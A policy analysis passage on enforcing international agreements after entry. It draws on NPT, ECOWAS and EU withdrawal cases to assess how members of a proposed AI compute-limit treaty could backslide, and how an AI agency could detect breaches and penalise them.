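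If the withdrawal was invalid, North Korea was still a member when it breached the treaty by carrying out the test, and it must still accept IAEA inspections. Leaving the withdrawal's validity unresolved lets governments keep making that claim without having to enforce it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a joint statement on North Korea's nuclear programme that 86 parties and the EU endorsed in May 2026.

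### Three Sahel states leave ECOWAS

After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with the country and froze Niger's assets, and Nigeria cut off the electricity exports that provided most of Niger's power. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. In September the three military governments signed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States.

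On 28 January 2024 Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. They called its sanctions inhumane, accused it of serving foreign powers and complained that it had not helped them against jihadist groups. The bloc's treaty requires a year's notice, so ECOWAS treated them as members until 29 January 2025. Within four weeks it lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, partly on humanitarian grounds. It later offered the three states another six months to reconsider, but they refused.

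Sanctions cannot fully explain the departures. ECOWAS had suspended Burkina Faso but never imposed a trade embargo on it, and Guinea, also suspended after a coup, did not leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the departures as an effort to save face. The three governments also had a security partnership to rely on, and by leaving together they remained allies.

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave up less by leaving ECOWAS than it might seem. They stayed in the West African monetary union, which has its own currency and lets people and goods move freely among its eight members. ECOWAS also asked its remaining members to keep recognising the three countries' travel documents and trade privileges for the time being. That protected traders and migrants who had no say in the decision, but it also kept L low, and other juntas could see that they could leave without losing much. ECOWAS lost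 its say over when the three countries hold elections. They remained in the African Union, which still had them under suspension.

### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Members of Iran's parliament have proposed leaving the NPT after almost every new form of pressure. They were preparing a bill in June 2025, according to ThePrint, soon after Israel began its air strikes. When UN sanctions returned that September, a parliamentary committee agreed on a draft text (Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025)). Another bill followed on 28 March 2026, a month into the new war.

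On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, a member of Iran's parliament submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that after two rounds of attacks it brought Iran only harm (Vetogate, *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, 2026). On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said that several exit bills were registered and that parliament would pass one quickly once the country's leadership decided to leave (Haqqin.az, *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО*, 2026). The leadership had not decided to leave, and the Guardian Council could veto any bill that parliament passed.

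Iran already has much of what leaving the treaty would give it. In 2025, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, told DW that staying in the treaty while limiting inspections keeps other governments uncertain about Iran's intentions, and that withdrawal would remove much of that uncertainty. The three months' notice would also give Israel and the United States time to consider another attack, and leaving could complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr power plant.

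Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of Azizi's committee, told reporters in September that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He said Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating the matter could be harmful. Further punishment could weaken this restraint. Iran has already suffered air strikes and renewed sanctions, two of the main consequences it would have feared from leaving, so L is smaller than it was in 2024.

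### Why Hungary and Poland stayed

Orbán spoke of taking over Brussels rather than leaving it, and Kaczyński repeatedly denied that he wanted a "Polexit". Both had good reasons to stay. Around three quarters of their countries' exports went to other EU members, and hundreds of thousands of their citizens worked elsewhere in the EU. The EU kept paying farm subsidies while it froze other funds. Membership also gave each government a veto, which Orbán used to bargain.

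Leaving would have been unpopular too. Polls in both countries consistently showed large majorities for membership. When Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the EU treaties in October 2021, large crowds demonstrated in Warsaw and other cities because they feared the ruling was a step towards leaving. Britain's long and difficult departure was also a discouraging example.

By contrast, Orbán's government did start to leave the International Criminal Court in 2025. The Court offered Hungary no market and no subsidies.

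For the two governments, then, M was very large and S never came close to it. The EU could probably have imposed much heavier penalties without driving either country out, but voting requirements and the Commission's caution held it back. Still, nobody knows how Hungarian or Polish voters would have reacted to a far harsher sanction, especially where the government controlled much of the media.

### How often states leave, and why

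Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. They see leaving mainly as a bargaining tactic. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from other members' preferences, or when their power is declining and they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Nationalist and populist governments are not consistently more likely to leave.

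About 90% of threats to withdraw do not end in withdrawal, by one estimate, though some win concessions. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then negotiated lower costs for itself and stayed. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 exits. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate unless many states left without a recorded threat or the two research teams counted threats differently.

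The most relevant result for enforcement is that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement mechanisms than other organisations. This is only partly reassuring. The result concerns the powers an organisation has, and the organisation may seldom use them against members that might leave. States that dislike enforcement may also never join such organisations.

One state's departure does not usually lead to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, citing their earlier paper *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), make an exception for the exit of a powerful state. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed within five years. Governments also watch what happens to a state that leaves, and can be discouraged from following if leaving harms it.

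### Proposals to make leaving the NPT costly

Most proposals for the NPT try to raise L. The Security Council endorsed versions of three of them in Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009, but mostly as principles and encouragement rather than new obligations.

One option is continuing liability, meaning that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. This is already the general rule in treaty law. It gives other governments a legal basis for pursuing a state that has left, but someone still has to enforce it.

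Another proposal would let suppliers demand the return of nuclear equipment and material if the recipient leaves. This would matter to a country with imported power reactors. It would have done little about North Korea, which made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, or about Iran's centrifuges, which came from the black market and Iranian workshops. A supplier would also need some way to remove equipment from a country that refused to hand it over.

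The third is automatic review by the Security Council whenever a state gives notice. The Council would examine the state's reasons before the three-month notice period ended, but any permanent member could veto action, and the Council's meeting in April 2003 produced nothing. Pierre Goldschmidt, the former IAEA safeguards chief, proposed that the Council agree on the consequences in advance, through a binding resolution that would treat withdrawal by a noncompliant state as a threat to international peace and keep its existing nuclear facilities under inspection. Like snapback, this would place the decision before there was a particular ally to protect.

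Eleven mostly Western countries have kept raising the subject of withdrawal, including in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). But the treaty's review conferences work by consensus, so a state considering withdrawal can help block new rules on it. Withdrawal was on the agenda of the 2026 conference, which ended without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over a sentence about Iran (Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

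Some governments object that Article X gives them a sovereign right to withdraw, and that penalties for using it would amend the treaty without their consent. A more general objection is that heavy losses on exit discourage states from joining. Suppose the invented state described earlier, which values membership at 5, sees a 30% chance that it will one day want to drop the reform. If leaving brings a further loss of 10, it would leave in that case, so joining is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 and the state joins. If the organisation raises that loss to 20, the state would keep the reform instead, at a net loss of 15. Joining is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1, and the state stays out.

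Real treaties show some sign of this trade-off. Exit clauses are more common in organisations that decide by majority than in those that require unanimity, which suggests that states want a way out where others can outvote them. But making a treaty harder to leave also makes the other members' promises more reliable, which increases the value of membership for a state that joins mainly to restrain its rivals. The objection matters little for the NPT, which already has 191 parties and few states left to attract. It matters much more for a new treaty that still needs signatories.

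## How members of an AI agreement could stop complying

A state that regretted joining an AI agreement could stay a member and comply less instead of withdrawing, as North Korea did from the NPT. No such agreement exists yet, but the nuclear and European cases suggest what forms backsliding could take, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to show which obligations a backsliding member would be failing to meet.

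### What compliance would consist of

The draft, first published in November 2025 and revised since, sets several FLOP thresholds for AI training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The member reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
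| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The AI agency, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Inspectors can only check these limits if they know where the chips are. Each member would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The *Summary* from MIRI, the research institute where Scher works, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Members would update a register of these chips at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any, and let inspectors verify how the chips were used. Factories whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

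Members would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that makes the agreement harder to verify. Each would need a national regulator to stay in touch with researchers and penalise violations. The AI agency could check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in companies and taking reports from whistleblowers.

### The forms backsliding could take

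The times in this table are rough estimates, because much depends on how openly a government acts.

| Form | Closest precedent | Who would notice | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repealing the national AI law, or not enforcing it | Croatia's change to its arrest warrant law, 2013 | Other governments and the press | Days for a repeal, years for non-enforcement |
| Weakening the AI regulator's budget or independence | Romania's dismissal of its chief anti-corruption prosecutor, 2018 | The regulator's staff, journalists, opposition parties | Days for a dismissal, years for gradual cuts |
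| Delaying or narrowing inspections | Iran's restrictions on the IAEA since 2025 | The inspectors | Days |
| Exempting military or intelligence projects | The exemption of submarine fuel from nuclear safeguards | Other members if the state claims an exemption, otherwise foreign intelligence or whistleblowers | Days if claimed openly, otherwise years |
| Running undeclared computing sites | Syria's reactor | Intelligence agencies, chip suppliers, whistleblowers | Weeks for a very large site, perhaps never for a small one |
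| Tolerating breaches by a favoured company | Poland's Turów coal mine, 2021 | Inspectors on site, employees, rival companies | Months or years |
| Keeping to a limit that technical progress has made meaningless | The IAEA's "significant quantities" | The AI agency's technical staff and outside researchers | One to three years |

Other governments would learn of a repeal as soon as the state published it. Croatia's change brought a threat of sanctions within three months. Non-enforcement is harder to spot, as when Hungary let its Glass Pockets Act go unenforced without repealing it.

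An AI regulator could decline in the same way. It might lose a tenth of its budget each year, or get a director loyal to the governing party, without any single change breaching the agreement. The first outward sign might be a chip register that arrives late, or several years in which the regulator issues no penalties. Protests helped protect Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors, but people may be less likely to protest in support of an AI regulator.

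Inspectors would notice obstruction immediately. Under the draft, a member has 24 hours to open a suspected site once the agreement's governing council calls for an inspection. But the deadline helps only if someone asks for an inspection. The chemical weapons treaty also lets members demand short-notice inspections, and Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that none has ever done so.

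Members would be tempted to seek military exemptions because, as *Treaty-Following AI* explains, monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets. Nuclear safeguards already allow a similar exemption, letting a state withdraw material for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. Scher and colleagues' draft does not exempt military sites, but it allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A government could ask for this treatment at more and more sites. Each request might be reasonable, and other governments with secrets of their own might not object.

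Poland's protection of the state-controlled company at the Turów mine came to light because the Czechs were losing groundwater. A prohibited AI training run would have no such effect on neighbouring countries, so the evidence would have to come from inspectors, employees or competitors. A government that relied on the AI company for military software would also have a reason to accept the company's explanation that it had miscounted.

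The states that lead in AI could also break their promises to the others. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the later enforcement of promises to share AI's benefits among the main hurdles for such agreements. A country that joined in return for cheap access to AI would soon notice if the access stopped, but it could do little except comply less itself.

### Obeying a limit that no longer limits much

According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. A member could obey the limit while its models improved a great deal. To offset this, the AI agency would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to less than one. The IAEA has a milder version of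 the problem with its "significant quantities", which some experts consider too high.

The draft mainly addresses the decline by banning the research that causes it. The AI agency's director could also tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. But research is harder to observe than training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

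Researchers are easier to track. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to the most advanced AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. A legal ban would also deter most of them. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, which Scher expects to be happening by the time any agreement takes effect.

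### How quickly a breach could happen

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the time they need to reach the draft's limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that ban training above a stated number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit. One of the others uses 10²⁵, and two use 10²⁷. The same assumption about chip speed gives these times:

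| Number of chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month, about as long as 1,000 chips would need to reach the lowest limit. Formal decisions have taken much longer. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in noncompliance 11 months after inspections began there, and found Syria in noncompliance almost four years after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor. The Board took 15 months to report Iran after the 2025 finding, long enough for 1,000 chips to complete 15 such runs. The EU Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's 2021 law almost five years after parliament passed it.

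A late finding may also achieve less than one did in the nuclear cases. Inspectors could oversee the destruction of Iraq's enrichment equipment, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy before anyone reaches a decision.

The 29 days cover only the computing. A government would first have to gather chips, data and staff, and someone might notice. One run just above the limit would not be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times as many operations as the limit allows. The danger would come from repeated or much larger runs, or from better methods.

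Members could also have less time to respond to a violation the longer the agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop improving their most advanced AI but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A country that starts six months behind and breaks the pause on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has many more chips by then. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the governing council cap chip production, which would slow the process Gan describes.

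### Whether AI breaches would be easier to see

AI breaches might still be clearer than the ones in Hungary, because a limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run leaves less room for argument than a requirement that courts be independent. Large data centres are also easy to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, mainly from satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts as possible sources.

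Most advanced AI chips can also be traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a small number of factories, which makes chips easier to monitor than a condition like judicial independence.

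This argument is strong for large undeclared sites and weaker for small ones. Detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100s, even when nobody is trying to hide the site, but 1,000 H100s are enough to exceed the strictest limit in a month. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, any site that could exceed it within about a year would be easy to see, but the limit would also permit far more capable models.

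Looking at a data centre from outside does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so proving a breach would often require access inside. Satellites would not help in judging whether a regulator had lost its independence or a prosecutor was protecting a company. Disputes about those breaches would resemble the ones over Hungary and Poland. Even when the facts are clear, a decision may be delayed, as the IAEA Board's decision on Iran was from 2003 to 2005.

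### How companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The existing evidence of slippage in AI policy comes from promises that are not backed by inspections or courts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, publish a safety framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework.

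The other twelve companies had published a safety framework, but often without promising anything definite. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found the wording so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. If an AI agreement used the same wording, it would be very hard to show that a member had breached it.

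Companies' records on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House from July 2023, varied widely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies and found that the six in an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The forum had published guidance on such commitments, which may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest AI developers and may have had more staff to work on them.

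Anthropic is the clearest case of a company dropping a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), provides for published risk reports and outside review. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers saw a broken commitment.

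In July 2026, a review by an outside group found that the leading companies, not just Anthropic, had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The reason Anthropic's executive gave can also support a binding agreement, because a company that drops a promise when its rivals have made none might keep it if they were all under the same rule. But that reason also suggests that members might quickly abandon an agreement once they suspected each other of cheating.

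### How governments have changed course since the summits

Governments have changed their policies too. All 28 governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, signed a non-binding declaration on cooperating over AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The declaration from the Seoul summit six months later called for a larger international network of AI safety institutes. China signed the first declaration but not the second, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts. It then signed the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

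Just before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies continued to test AI models.

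These policy changes did not breach a treaty, because the declarations were not binding and neither required a government to keep a particular law or institute. A new president may reverse a predecessor's order. But an AI agreement would have to last through many such changes of government, and in Hungary and Poland the steep decline also began when a new government took office.

AI companies keep signing new safety pledges. In September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several developers agreed to ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Trump called the White House agreement "morally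 binding", but the one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

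## What enforcement after entry an AI agency would need

No AI agency exists, and the commitments that governments made on AI in the autumn of 2026 set no penalties for breaking them. One of these is the Paris Call, which heads of government and company chiefs signed on 9 November. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warnings, but they have yet to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text has no provision for a signatory that breaks its promises, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Nine governments signed,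 including Britain, France and Japan, but the United States and China did not. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 without signing anything, and by September the AI chips licensed for sale to China had still not shipped (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House that month while Donald Trump resisted curbs. They agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After a further meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary said that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that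 use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### What four proposals provide for a member in breach

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on enforcement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), published online alongside a 2025 book on superintelligent AI, has nearly identical articles but a much larger governing council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government AI safety institutes would judge whether a model was too dangerous to develop further. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues,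 2024) proposes a broad treaty to which governments would add detailed protocols, starting with one on public safety.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Scholefield and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach | The council, after a member complains | The council, after a member complains | Blank for states; safety institutes judge models | An adjudicator, with an agency monitoring members |
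| Who decides on penalties | The council, at first the United States and China | A council of 15 states | Blank | A political council |
| Majority needed | Consensus | Simple majority | Blank | Blank |
| Penalty | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions, "protective actions" | The same | Blank | Sanctions, of a kind left blank |
| Whether the accused votes | No rule against it | No rule against it | Blank | Blank |
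| How a state leaves | 12 months' notice, after removing or disabling its large chip clusters | The same | Blank | Blank |

Under the first two drafts, a member that suspects another must ask it for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the answer does not settle the matter, the council can take up the case. Because Scher and colleagues require consensus and do not exclude the accused from it, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

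"Protective actions" include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Any member could take them as a last resort, without a council vote, if there was credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligent AI. The council would review them afterwards, and a founder that had taken such action could again block criticism of itself.

Scholefield and colleagues make states responsible for enforcing the treaty, including by pausing dangerous models. This covers a company that disobeys its government, but not a government that ignores the treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement procedures need more work.

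### Who should judge a breach

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose separating technical findings from political decisions. The IAEA's Board makes both, which helps explain why it found Romania in noncompliance because of 100 milligrams of plutonium but made no such finding against South Korea. If technical staff published their own findings, governments could still decline to punish a friendly state, but the finding would remain on record and a later council could act on it.

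This might only move the political pressure to whoever controls the experts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either founder could veto the technical body's decisions. The 15-state council would need a two-thirds vote to appoint or recall the agency's director, which gives the staff more protection. Experts also cannot settle every dispute. They can estimate how many operations a training run used, but deciding whether a national regulator has lost its independence also takes political judgement. Technical findings would probably work best for disputes about chips, training runs and inspectors' access.

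An AI agreement could bar the accused member from voting, as Article 7 does. But in a council of two, this would leave the accused's main rival as the only judge, so the rule needs a larger council. In a council of 15, the other 14 members would vote, and eight would be a majority.

Excluding the accused's allies is harder, because someone has to decide who counts as an ally. Governments could take away a likely dissenter's vote by accusing it too, which was the problem with barring Hungary from voting on Poland. Majority voting makes excluding allies less necessary, since one loyal ally cannot block a decision by the other 13 states.

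### When penalties should take effect

Some governments would rather abstain than vote openly against a powerful state. Suppose each of the 14 has a 40% chance of supporting a penalty, a 30% chance of opposing it and a 30% chance of abstaining, and that they decide independently. If the penalty needs eight votes in favour, it passes about 15% of the time. If it takes effect automatically and blocking it requires eight votes, it stands about 97% of the time. UN sanctions on Iran returned under the second kind of rule, and the EU may use one for new members.

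The reversed vote gives a lot of power to whoever starts the process, and a country could lose weeks of computing to a false alarm. Governments may refuse to join an agreement that can punish them by default. A compromise would be to reverse the vote only for measures the agency can quickly undo, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Destroying equipment would still need a majority in favour.

Small early penalties have a similar purpose, because governments impose them more readily than large ones. The two detailed drafts list penalties of increasing severity but do not require the council to impose them in order, except that force should come last. An agency could fix the order in advance, with extra inspectors if a state files its chip register late, a halt to new chips if it refuses a visit, and trade sanctions if a breach is confirmed.

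A gradual sequence of penalties may be too slow for AI. A thousand chips could reach the draft's training limit in 29 days, perhaps before the second penalty took effect. A rich government might also accept small penalties and carry on, as Hungary did with a fine of €1 million a day. The first step would therefore have to stop the suspect activity. Under the draft agreement, as MIRI explains, operators would have to shut down a facility if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. A shutdown would cause an honest member to lose some computing time and force a cheating one to stop or openly defy the inspectors.

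### Benefits that a member must keep earning

An AI agency could renew its leverage after entry by supplying benefits continuously, such as chips, access to AI models or shared safety research. In the first section's example, a government lost 20 by keeping a reform and faced only a 10% chance of a sanction if it dropped it. If the agency had to approve every chip delivery, it could stop one without a vote, and the chance might rise to 90%. If the deliveries were worth 25, the government would then expect to lose 22.5 by dropping the reform, which is more than the 20 it would lose by keeping it.

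Several proposals include measures that could help enforce conditions after a state has joined. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve the most powerful permitted AI systems for a joint international laboratory, so members would depend on it for continued access. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising incentives. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, or the United States and China could install "kill switches" in each other's data centres.

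The agreement's own limits would weaken some of this leverage. Countries keep buying chips partly because better ones appear, and the draft would weaken that incentive by banning research into more efficient AI chips. A member with a large stock could manage without deliveries until its chips wore out, and a country that held a copy of a model would not need continued access to it. Licences built into the chips would preserve the leverage but would also give hackers a way to disable a country's computing. A supplier might also withhold approval over an unrelated quarrel, as Greece blocked Macedonia over its name. States that feared this would try to make their own chips.

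Membership as a whole could also depend on periodic recertification. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that certifies whether states meet international AI standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If each certificate expired after a year or two, members would have to show that they still met the entry conditions, and the agency could respond to a gradual decline without waiting for an open breach. The two detailed drafts provide for conferences every three years to review how the agreement is working, but neither requires states to renew their membership.

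Reviews can become routine, as the EU's 16 years of monitoring in Bulgaria and Romania showed. Refusing a certificate to a large economy would hurt every country that trades with it, so reviewers would be under pressure to renew. A backsliding government could then cite the renewal to defend its record.

### Equal rules and a way back

Smaller states have more reason to accept intrusive inspections if the founders accept them too. The NPT has long drawn complaints because it recognises five nuclear powers, and the EU's plan for new members has drawn similar ones. Scher and colleagues apply the same training limits to everyone, but only the founders can amend the agreement. The 15-state version is more equal because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council get permanent seats on its council but no vetoes there, and any member can block an amendment.

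Scher and colleagues defend the founders' privileges on the grounds that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They are probably right that both would demand special treatment, but a veto over findings protects the two members whose breaches would matter most. Each founder could keep a veto over changes to the rules while giving up its vote in cases against itself.

A punished member also needs a stated way to regain good standing. The IAEA Statute lacks one, and Iraq waited until 2010 for the Security Council to lift the last weapons-related sanctions. The two detailed drafts end protective actions once the agency certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, or once the state has surrendered or destroyed the chips. They do not specify when other penalties end.

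If the conditions for restoring benefits are fixed, a government can do the minimum to recover them and then resume its violations. The risk is greater with AI because no inspector can be sure that a state has deleted every copy of a banned model. The agency could restore benefits in stages as it saw reforms working, and keep extra inspectors in place for several years.

### Testing the rules on two members

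A member that breaks the agreement could be a mid-sized country that imports all its chips, or a leading AI power with its own chip designers, advanced models and nuclear weapons.

| Rule | Importing state | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate technical findings | Give other members grounds to act | Give rivals grounds to act, though it can publish its own evidence |
| No vote for the accused | Costs it one vote at most | Removes its veto, if it ever agreed to the rule |
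| Reversed vote | Penalty probably stands | Penalty may stand, but other states have to carry it out |
| Small early penalties | Agency can halt deliveries | It can refuse to switch off its chips |
| Continuous benefits | Strong leverage | Weak leverage, since it supplies many of them |
| Recertification | It loses trade | Its trading partners lose too |
| Equal rules | Make joining more attractive | Make joining less attractive |
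| Way back | It has good reason to use it | It would probably negotiate its own terms |

Suppose the importing state secretly moves 1,000 chips out of a monitored data centre. If the agency relied on the chip register's 90-day updates, the government could complete three runs at the limit before anyone noticed. Inspectors on site would notice much sooner. The agency could then stop deliveries and order the remaining chips switched off, which would quickly affect the country's companies and public services. Leaving the agreement would not help the state, because non-members are not allowed to own large clusters of AI chips. These measures should work well here unless a leading power wants to protect the country, perhaps because it has a military base there. Sending all deliveries through the agency would make such protection harder.

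Enforcement would be hardest against the leading power, which may supply the benefits that the agency would threaten to withhold and may hold a veto over withholding them. Even so, that power depends on other states to some extent. MIRI notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore cut off future supplies, but both rely on the United States for their security, and a power that already had millions of chips could continue for years without new ones.

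Its main restraint is what the other powers would do. They could suspend their own compliance, and the law of treaties permits this when one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint restraint is worth 10 a year to the leading power and an open race is worth 2. Breaking the agreement brings 25 in the first year, before its rivals respond. If the government values each year at a fraction d of the year before, it does better by complying when

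10 > 25 × (1 − d) + 2 × d

This holds when d is above about 0.65. If faster detection cut the first-year gain to 15, d would only have to exceed about 0.38, so quick detection would restrain a more impatient government. But the threat fails if a one-year head start gives the power a permanent lead, because it would then have little to fear from its rivals' response.

Reciprocal suspension also risks destroying the agreement it is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues note that in 2019 the United States left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations, and that in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the treaty either. An AI race could restart faster than missile production because the chips would already be in place, and a mistaken accusation could trigger it as easily as a correct one.

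The other powers could reduce this risk by suspending only the obligation the violator had broken, for a fixed period such as 60 days, while all sides kept admitting inspectors. Iran's restrictions on the IAEA show how much other governments lose when inspections become part of the dispute. But a power that believed its rival was weeks from a decisive advance might not accept these limits.

### Whether persuasion works better than punishment

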